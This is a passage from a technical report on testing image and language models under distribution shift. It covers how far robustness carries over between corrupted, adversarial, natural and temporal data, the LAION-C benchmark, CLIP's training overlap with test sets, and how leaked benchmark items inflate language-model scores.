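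A follow-up, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021), counted how many generated errors a filter would remove. The filter used a detector called Outlier Exposure to score how unusual each image was, and rejected any image that scored higher than 99% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the filter rejected 55% of the 24,646 errors from a generator guided by neuron coverage, and about 10% of the 3,656 errors when KMNC was the guide. Retraining on errors that passed the filter gave a model 10% more accurate than retraining on unfiltered errors, while retraining only on rejected errors lowered accuracy by an average of 55%.

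These results are a good reason to check generated tests, but the filter is the wrong check for a suite meant to include OOD data, because it measures how unusual an image is and can't tell whether its label is correct. A photograph taken in thick fog may be unusual and still show a car, while a 6 that a generator has rotated into a 9 looks ordinary but is still labelled 6. Hu and colleagues used the same detector for the opposite purpose, keeping their rotated, brightened and attacked images because high scores confirmed that they were shifted. Wang, Xie and colleagues criticize generators that ignore distribution, because they may produce many versions of the same error, and generators that stay within the training distribution, because they miss valid OOD inputs.

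Zhang and colleagues describe their attacked film reviews as natural and semantically valid, but one of the two attacks is called Banana Word Swap. If this is the example of that name in the TextAttack software's tutorial, it replaces words with "banana". A person could probably still tell whether a review is positive after a few words were replaced, but not if those words included "dull" or "superb". As with other attacks on text, the reliable way to check that the labels still hold is to have people relabel a sample.

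### Dividing a labelling budget

A tester who draws one random sample from a mixed pool learns only the average accuracy for that mixture. For the pool of ordinary and attacked digits, that average would be about 50%, although LeNet-5 gets nearly all of the ordinary digits right and nearly all of the attacked ones wrong. To learn the accuracy for each kind of shift, the tester needs a separate random sample from each.

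Estimating accuracy separately for each kind of shift uses up a labelling budget quickly. If a model's accuracy is about 90%, a random sample of 50 inputs gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. A margin of 5 points takes about 140 inputs, and a margin of 2 points takes about 860. Splitting Zhang and colleagues' largest main budget of 200 inputs equally among the four kinds would leave 50 for each, which is enough to detect only a large drop in accuracy.

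Corrupted and adversarial inputs need few new labels, so most of the labelling can go to natural and temporal data. With 400 labels, for example, a tester could label 140 random inputs from a new source and 140 from a later period, for a margin of error of about 5 points on each accuracy estimate. Another 70 could go to the inputs that DSA or DeepGini ranks as riskiest, which the tester should leave out of the accuracy estimates. The tester could use the last 50 to check the labels of altered inputs. If all 50 are correct, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the altered inputs have wrong labels.

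## Does robustness to one kind carry over to the others?

If models that cope with noise and blur also coped with photographs from another country or a later year, testers could avoid labelling much of their natural and temporal data. Some studies compare finished models to see whether those that do well on one kind of shift also do well on another. Others train a model against one kind and check whether it improves on another. The two methods can give different answers, because something else, such as a larger network, may raise a finished model's scores on both kinds.

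### From one corruption to another

Carry-over is limited even within a single kind of shift. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measured it for 40 image corruptions by training networks on one corruption and testing them on another. Suppose training on blur raises the share of accuracy that a network keeps under blur by 30 points, and training on noise raises that same share by 15. Half of the benefit then carries over from noise to blur. If 30% carries over from blur to noise, the pair's overlap score is the average, 0.4.

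Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar overlap scores into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. They measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 if they were in different categories. A model's robustness to noise therefore barely predicts its robustness to colour changes.

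Training on many corruptions doesn't necessarily help with a new one. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) created 31 corruptions for handwritten digits and trained a small network on all but one of them. The network's average accuracy on the missing corruption was 91.7%, compared with 90.4% without training on corruptions. Training on all 31 gave 98.0%.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran the same experiment with 13 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and got a much larger gain, with average accuracy rising from 76.4% to 91.9%. Many of the corruptions are similar to others on the list. Accuracy under shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, but the training data still included two other types of noise. Fog is not closely similar to any of the others, and accuracy under fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, though it had less room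 to improve.

*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the same shift becomes slightly stronger.

### From corrupted to natural

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions, several PGD attacks and seven natural shifts. Of the models, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness and 30 were trained on much more data than usual. The researchers measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Among the models without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Differences in robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation in these models'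 effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

ImageNetV2 is poorly suited to this comparison because models hardly differ in effective robustness there. Among the more accurate models, the outliers that Taori and colleagues list gain at most 2.1 points, and chance typically moves a score on 10,000 images by about half a point. But they reached similar conclusions on their other natural sets, so the small differences on ImageNetV2 can't be the whole explanation.

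They also found that robustness to no single corruption consistently predicted performance on new datasets. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted it better than most, but models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

Laugros and colleagues thought that a better choice of corruptions would predict natural robustness more accurately. They built 1,000 test suites, each with three corruptions from each of their six categories, and compared these suites with ImageNet-C. The table gives the correlation between a model's loss of accuracy on the corruptions and its loss on each natural set.

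| Natural set | Balanced suites (average) | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| Mean | 0.748 | 0.702 |

Balance seems to matter as well as size, since suites of only 12 corruptions, two per category, still averaged 0.740. But the improvement over ImageNet-C is small for a study of 21 models. With that many models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.87. (The comparison uses the same models for every suite, so the difference is less uncertain than that range suggests.)

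The two studies' results for ImageNetV2, 0.24 and 0.857, are not directly comparable because the studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, which depends on a model's original accuracy. An ordinary model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet loses 12.5 points on ImageNetV2, and one with 80% loses 11.4, according to the line that Recht and colleagues fitted. If more accurate models also lose less under corruption, the two losses will correlate even when no model has any effective robustness. Laugros and colleagues considered their models' clean accuracies comparable, which is doubtful because the models range from a small ResNet-18 to very large networks with extra training data.

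A tester who is only choosing among finished models can make some use of the higher correlations. Taori and colleagues' result is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether training on noise will help with new photographs. Corruptions are also a better guide when the natural shift resembles them. For street scenes, Agnihotri and colleagues found a strong correlation between models' average performance under synthetic corruptions and in real bad weather.

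Robustness to natural shifts doesn't guarantee robustness to corruption. CLIP, which was trained on a web-scale set of captioned images, is known for its effective robustness on natural test sets such as ImageNet-R. But *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that shot noise lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 44.1%. CLIP thus kept 65% of its accuracy, while a ResNet-50 kept 70%. Under snow and motion blur, the two models kept nearly equal shares. DINOv2, which was trained on a large, curated set of unlabeled images, kept 87% under shot noise, so a model with a large training set can still do well on corrupted images.

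Corrupted and natural inputs also affect a model's confidence differently. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested a ResNet-50 on familiar classes with unfamiliar subtypes, as when a model must recognize a dog breed missing from its training data. It also tested the model on corruptions that caused the same loss of accuracy. Average confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption but only 9.9 under the subtype shift. A firm that uses corrupted images to set the threshold for a low-confidence alarm may therefore miss an equally harmful natural shift.

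### Between adversarial and corrupted

For the final *MNIST-C* test set, Mu and Gilmer kept 15 of their 31 corruptions. An ordinary small network scored 99.2% on clean digits and 91.2% on the corrupted ones. Three adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the ordinary network on the corrupted digits, so their accuracy was roughly 79% to 82%. Two other networks designed to resist attacks also did worse.

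The size of the changes helps explain this. Nearly all pixel values in these digit images are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), and attacks are usually allowed to change each value by at most 0.3. A network can defeat such attacks by rounding every value to 0 or 1, with a cutoff of about 0.5, and earlier research had found that Mądry and colleagues' network does this. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.3, rounding makes it black again. But if fog raises the whole background to 0.6, rounding turns the background white and the digit disappears.

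That trick doesn't work on colour photographs, whose pixels take every value, and the results on them are more favourable. The table shows Yin and colleagues' accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severity levels. The last column is the adversarially trained network's error rate divided by the ordinary network's.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
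| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 3.41 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 0.46 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 0.53 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 1.30 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 2.55 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 2.73 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 1.08 |

Whether adversarial training appeared to help depended on the metric. It raised average accuracy by nearly four points but made mean corruption error (mCE) 8% worse. Because mCE averages the error ratios, it gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. Under brightness changes, for example, accuracy fell by only eight points, but the error rate more than doubled.

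Much of the harm is the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes, which was nine points here. Relative to each network's own clean accuracy, fog was the only one of the 15 corruptions that lowered the defended network's accuracy more than the ordinary network's. However, Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training lowered accuracy at the strongest contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%.

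One explanation treats an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, but fog and changes in contrast mainly affect the gradual changes. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on the gradual changes, so it helps with noise and blur but can make the network less accurate in fog.

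To test this, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed size in different frequency bands. At the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one, but at high frequencies the adversarially trained network did much better. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) reports a training experiment in which pushing an adversarially trained network back towards high frequencies improved its accuracy under fog and contrast changes but lowered it under noise.

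The frequency of the noise may also affect how well clean accuracy predicts accuracy under noise. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found one of the weakest relationships between the two for ordinary Gaussian noise. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, which makes it smoother, the linear fit was much better, with an R² of 0.93.

The frequency explanation is incomplete, though. If it were complete, training on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog should help a network in fog, but this training lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but can't ignore low frequencies because these carry most of the content of a natural image.

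In the other direction, corruption robustness gives little protection against attacks. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked it with AutoAttack at the usual limits. One of the methods, PixMix, blends training images with fractals and other complex pictures.

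| Training | Clean | Corrupted | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With noise | 88.7 | 82.3 | 4.1 | 38.0 |
| PixMix | 94.1 | 88.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial | 83.9 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 59.4 |

PixMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 14 points, but the network still failed on nearly every attacked image. Training with noise is a partial exception, because it gave real protection against the L2 attack. This may be because of a theoretical link, mentioned by Mu and Gilmer, between robustness to Gaussian noise and robustness to perturbations of limited L2 size.

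Adversarial training improved the corruption score by only one point, which fits the view in *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification* (Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues, 2022) that it helps only marginally with corruptions. The paper proposes a method for improving both kinds of robustness without retraining. For each plausible class, the method searches near the input for the version that the model most confidently assigns to that class. It then attacks each version and chooses the class whose confidence falls least. The paper reports gains against corruptions and, for adversarially trained models, against attacks. The method runs several attack searches for every image it classifies, so it would be slow in use.

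### From adversarial to natural

Adversarial training helps with some natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested models on two sets of video frames in which neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person, and scored each model on its worst frame within a short stretch of video. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set and 4.9 on the other, perhaps because the small differences between frames resemble the changes they were trained on.

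Taori and colleagues also calculated relative robustness, the shifted accuracy of a defended model minus that of the same network without the defence. For ResNet-50 networks, this averaged −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second, so the defended networks were still less accurate on the shifted data, on average. They lost less accuracy between frames, but their accuracy was lower to begin with.

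The clearest gain was on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, cartoons and toys. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended version. This may be because drawings lack the fine texture of photographs, which gives an advantage to a network that relies less on fine detail.

All these tests used images that nobody had attacked. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether defences still work when an attacker alters images from a shifted dataset. It evaluated 706 defended models under 23 dataset shifts and six types of attack that the models had not trained against, in about 60,700 evaluations. It found that the defences generalize poorly to shifted data, but that robust accuracy on familiar images strongly predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones, with an almost perfectly linear relationship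 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. RobustBench had reported a similar pattern for only three shifts and 39 models, all with similar architectures, which Li and colleagues consider too narrow a basis for prediction.

A leaderboard of defences may therefore rank models usefully for new data but overstate how well they will resist attacks on it. For instance, the CIFAR-10 leader's 73.7% robust accuracy was measured on attacked versions of CIFAR-10's own test images, and would probably be lower on photographs from another source.

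The evidence for language models is limited. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found a neutral to negative relationship between the two types of robustness in two Llama 2 models and a positive one in the larger Mixtral. The paper suggests that size and architecture both matter, but presents this conclusion as tentative, and three models are too few to separate their effects.

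### Does more training data help with everything?

In Taori and colleagues' study, training on more data was the only change that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were uneven. On ImageNet-R, models trained with extra data had up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, a network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy, only slightly less than the expected 8.6, and another network trained on the same collection showed no improvement.

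Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed colours, laid geometric patterns over images, altered objects, and used ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of these attacks used gradients or searched for a model's weaknesses, so by the definitions used here, the study concerns corrupted and natural shifts, despite its title.

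The researchers measured the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change. Each tenfold increase in training data went with a 3.2-point reduction in this failure rate. But larger models usually have larger training sets, and the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59. When the researchers fitted both together, they got

failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

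A tenfold increase in data now reduces the failure rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size reduces it by 12.5 points. Over the study's whole range of training sets, data alone would reduce the failure rate by about 2 points instead of 13.

These estimates are rough, because the models also differ in architecture, training method and the quality of their data. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so their results don't show that ordinary training on more data protects a model against an attacker who can search for inputs that make it fail.

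### Does any of this help with later data?

There is very little direct evidence. No published study seems to have tested, across a range of models, whether those more robust to corruption or attack also decline more slowly on later data. Holzinger and Colletti wrote in July 2026 that researchers knew comparatively little even about how architecture affects long-term drift.

Ponte and colleagues' test of Windows malware detectors comes closest to testing whether adversarial robustness carries over to temporal shifts. Most deep networks scored poorly both on later data and under attack, but this doesn't show whether the detectors that best resist attacks also stay accurate longest. Robustness to natural shifts may not carry over to temporal shifts, since methods for handling natural shifts brought no consistent gain on *Wild-Time*.

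A more encouraging result comes from *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), which combines several models in a method designed to withstand changes in class frequencies. The method also performed well under subpopulation and temporal shift, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness across shifts. However, its mathematical guarantee covers only changes in the proportions of groups whose contents stay the same. Class frequencies often change over time, so the method may be helping with the label shift within a temporal shift rather than with new kinds of input.

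### What a combined score hides

Spratling argues for testing every classifier on several kinds of data and averaging the results. The proposed benchmark covers clean, corrupted and adversarial images, images of classes the model was not trained on, and unrecognizable images such as scrambled pixels. It does not include natural or temporal shifts as this report defines them.

The model may decline to answer when its confidence is low. The tester sets the confidence cut-off so that the model accepts 95% of the clean images it classifies correctly, then uses the same cut-off for all other images. The model scores a point when it accepts an image and classifies it correctly, or when it declines an image that it would have misclassified or that belongs to none of its classes. The table gives the results for the same four CIFAR-10 networks as before. The last column averages only the clean, corrupted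 and adversarial scores.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Unknown classes | Unrecognizable | Mean of all five | Mean of known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 59.2 |
| With noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 67.9 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 | 61.3 |
| Adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 | 78.1 |

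PixMix has the highest overall mean even though it fails on almost all adversarial images. Adversarial training ranks last of the four across all five kinds of data, but first across the three with known classes. The ranking therefore depends on giving unknown and unrecognizable images two-fifths of the weight. The means also depend on the cut-off. The ordinary network's mean falls from 63.0 to 48.1 if it has to accept 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

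Spratling also tested leading models from RobustBench. Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 86.4 on adversarial images but only 21.2 on unrecognizable ones. Spratling concludes that much of the work on such defences may have been wasted, because an attacker could submit random images instead. This weakness is serious for a system that accepts images from anyone, but it matters much less if every input is sure to belong to a known class. How much each kind should count depends on the deployment, so a tester should report the score for each kind alongside any average.

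The table gives the evidence for each pair of kinds, starting with carry-over between corruptions.

| Robustness to | Carries over to | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption | Another corruption | Mixed | Strong within a category, weak between categories (Laugros and colleagues) |
| Corrupted | Natural | Mixed | Weak after allowing for ordinary accuracy, stronger in real bad weather |
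| Corrupted | Adversarial | Mostly does not | PixMix gives almost no protection, noise training gives some under an L2 limit |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | Mixed | Often helps with noise and blur in photographs, hurts in fog and on *MNIST-C* |
| Adversarial | Natural | Mixed | Helps on ImageNet-R, no clear link on ImageNetV2 |
| Natural | Corrupted | Mixed | CLIP loses much of its accuracy under noise, DINOv2 loses little |
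| Natural | Temporal | Little evidence | No consistent gain on *Wild-Time* |
| Corrupted or adversarial | Temporal | Untested | No direct comparison found |

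## Are the test sets still new to models trained on the web?

A test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to some training data. If a malware detector was trained on one year's apps, its testers can check what the training data contained. Web-scale models are trained on hundreds of millions of images or more, including noisy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs, as well as sketches and cartoons. A high score on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-Sketch may therefore mean that such a model handles unfamiliar images well, or that it was trained on similar images.

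Overlap between training and test data matters most when the training data contain the test items themselves, because the model can then reproduce memorized answers. If the training data contain only other items of the same kind, such as other foggy photographs, the score is still a fair measure of accuracy in fog, but it doesn't show how the model would perform under a shift absent from its training data.

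### LAION-C: distortions the web lacks

ImageNet-C's corruptions are easy to find on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and found examples similar to all four families of corruption. They also found that large models trained on such data lost little accuracy as severity increased, and that scores levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. ImageNet-C has become saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

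Li and colleagues built LAION-C as a replacement, with six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and displaces the colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
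- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensity levels. The original images come from ImageNet's validation set, with 273 for each of 16 classes such as bird, boat and chair, and the distorted versions total about 131,000. The researchers tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

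They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each gave 600 answers, for a total of 11,400.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. Random guessing would score about 6%. The last two columns show results for ViT-H, a large vision transformer, before and after the researchers trained it on other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions.

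| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

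The best models match the best people on the first three distortions and beat them by a wide margin on the other three. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so "best person" means the best of about six people, each giving 300 answers per distortion. The resulting margin of error is five or six points, which is larger than any gap in the first three rows. The gaps in the last three rows are far too large to be due to chance.

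Models may beat people in those rows by using a different method. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest, so often little of it is left to recognize. Li and colleagues suggest that models use the visible background. People and models also tend to fail on different images. The result is good evidence that these models can classify very strange images, but weaker evidence that they recognize objects robustly, since the background may be a shortcut.

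### Is a hard test a new test?

To show that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues searched LAION for images similar to those in each benchmark, compared how difficult the benchmarks are, and measured how far each one's images are from LAION's.

Difficulty is the weakest of these signs that a test set is new to a model. Every model would fail on a completely black photograph, however many it had trained on, because the image contains no information about the answer. Li and colleagues chose LAION-C's intensity levels so that, at the top level, either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess. Low scores on the benchmark are therefore partly a result of its design. High scores don't show that a test set is familiar either, because a model may do well by generalizing.

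The extra training on distorted images is more informative. ViT-H's accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the images still contained enough information and the model had not yet learned to use it. On Luminance Checkerboard it started at 88.2%, which leaves little sign of a problem with unfamiliar images. (The figures for two distortions need caution. The paper's breakdown by level implies that ViT-H scored about 12% on Geometric Shapes and 45% on Stickers before the extra training, instead of the 64.4% and 24.6% in its summary.)

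For the distance, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network computes for two sets of images. If the features have means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, then

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The distance between two sets is zero when they have the same means and covariances. With features from a version of CLIP, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

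This shows that LAION-C's images are less like LAION's as a whole, but FID can't show that LAION lacks such images. A test set of sketches could be far from the average web image even if the training data included millions of sketches. The search can prove that a corruption is present but not that a distortion is absent. Together, the evidence makes it likely that LAION-C is newer to these models than ImageNet-C is, though probably not equally for all six distortions. The code for Glitched, for instance, was inspired by a public program for making glitch art.

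The new benchmark also ranks models much as the old one does. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means the two benchmarks ordered about 83% of model pairs the same way.

LAION-C's distortions are more novel than familiar corruptions but less realistic. A car's camera may meet fog or motion blur, but it will not produce a mosaic of other people's photographs. Li and colleagues intend LAION-C as a stand-in for surprises that nobody can list in advance. That aim is reasonable, but Laugros and colleagues found that robustness barely carries over between dissimilar corruptions, which is a reason to doubt that six distortions can represent all the others. Familiar corruptions are still useful for testing specific conditions. An engineer who needs to know whether a camera system works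 in fog should test it in fog, even if its training data included many foggy images.

### Has CLIP seen the sketches before?

CLIP's high scores on natural test sets raised the same question, and two experiments seemed to give opposite answers. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, a search for training images that closely resembled test images. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of sketches with a duplicate in the training data, but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

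That difference doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, because objects that people often draw may also be easier to recognize. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP without the similar images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. This left LAION no closer to the test images than ImageNet was.

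Researchers deleted about 8.3 million of CLIP's 201 million training images because they closely matched images in ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on that test set fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend among models trained on ImageNet alone predicts about 14% at the same ImageNet accuracy. A similar deletion for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The researchers concluded that close matches in the training data could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

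But deleting every close match to a sketch of a dog can leave thousands of sketches of cats, from which a model can learn how sketches work. In their later study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the first experiment's deletions were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and similar pictures. This time they tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They set the threshold so that about 98% of the images accepted as photographs would be photographs, and this left 57 million images. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

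The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained on three sets of 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The strict threshold used to remove them also removed many ambiguous images, such as collages, which might themselves have helped. Putting back only clear renditions restored the lost accuracy, so most of the loss came from the missing style. The relative drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, but these are small by current standards, and the researchers only conjecture that it would be similar for larger ones.

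The two experiments are compatible. CLIP can recognize a sketch without having trained on it or anything very close to it, but it does need to have trained on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the appearance of OOD generalization as an illusion, which is fair if the question is whether large training sets enable models to handle entirely new styles. "Illusion" would be the wrong word for a company that wants to sort drawings, because the model does recognize them. Photographs also helped, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

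### New copies of old exams

The usual worry about language models is that they have memorized the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that finding a question on the web doesn't prove that a model has memorized it. A more direct check is to write a new exam of the same difficulty and see whether scores drop.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems from 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and aimed for a set number of solution steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed.

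A new test set is useful only if it is no harder than the old one, in this case GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so a model can memorize part of a test and also learn the skill.

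Most benchmarks have no carefully matched copy. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a demanding standard for such a copy. If the model hasn't seen either set, someone who reads only the text of an item should be unable to tell which set it came from. Careful matching matters because, for example, much of the drop on ImageNetV2, a repeat collection, came from how the researchers had selected the new images.

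Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones, but *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) shows that it can also mislead. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, rewording lowered accuracy by about 21 points even for models that had not trained on the test. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from each model's drop. They tested this method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. It flagged 75% of the models in the standard leak condition but none of those trained on a reworded version of the test. Comparing the reworded questions with newly generated ones did reveal training on a reworded test.

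Across 47 public models and four benchmarks, rankings on original and reworded questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. With newly generated questions, the correlation was 0.972. Memorization may raise every model's scores without changing the order if all the models have memorized about the same amount. But these models come from families several generations old, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and they differ so much in ability that modest leaks of test questions would seldom change their order.

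The latest results suggest that newer models differ more in how much they have memorized. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if it was not in the input and the model wrote out its full question and reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

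ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. Marking every leaked item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last.

This is strong evidence of a leak, but the adjusted score is a poor estimate of ability because it assumes the model could not have solved any leaked item on its own. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives ERNIE's accuracy on the items it did not reproduce.

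| Test | Leaked items | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the other items, although only six were left in HumanEval. It may have memorized some of those too without being able to reproduce them exactly, so these figures are probably too high. Its real ability could be anywhere between the last two columns, and a matched new exam would narrow that range considerably.

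*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also retested AI agents on 89 software tasks after changing the tasks' requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder. Without comparison to a model known not to have trained on the original tasks, it is unclear how much of either drop is due to memorization.

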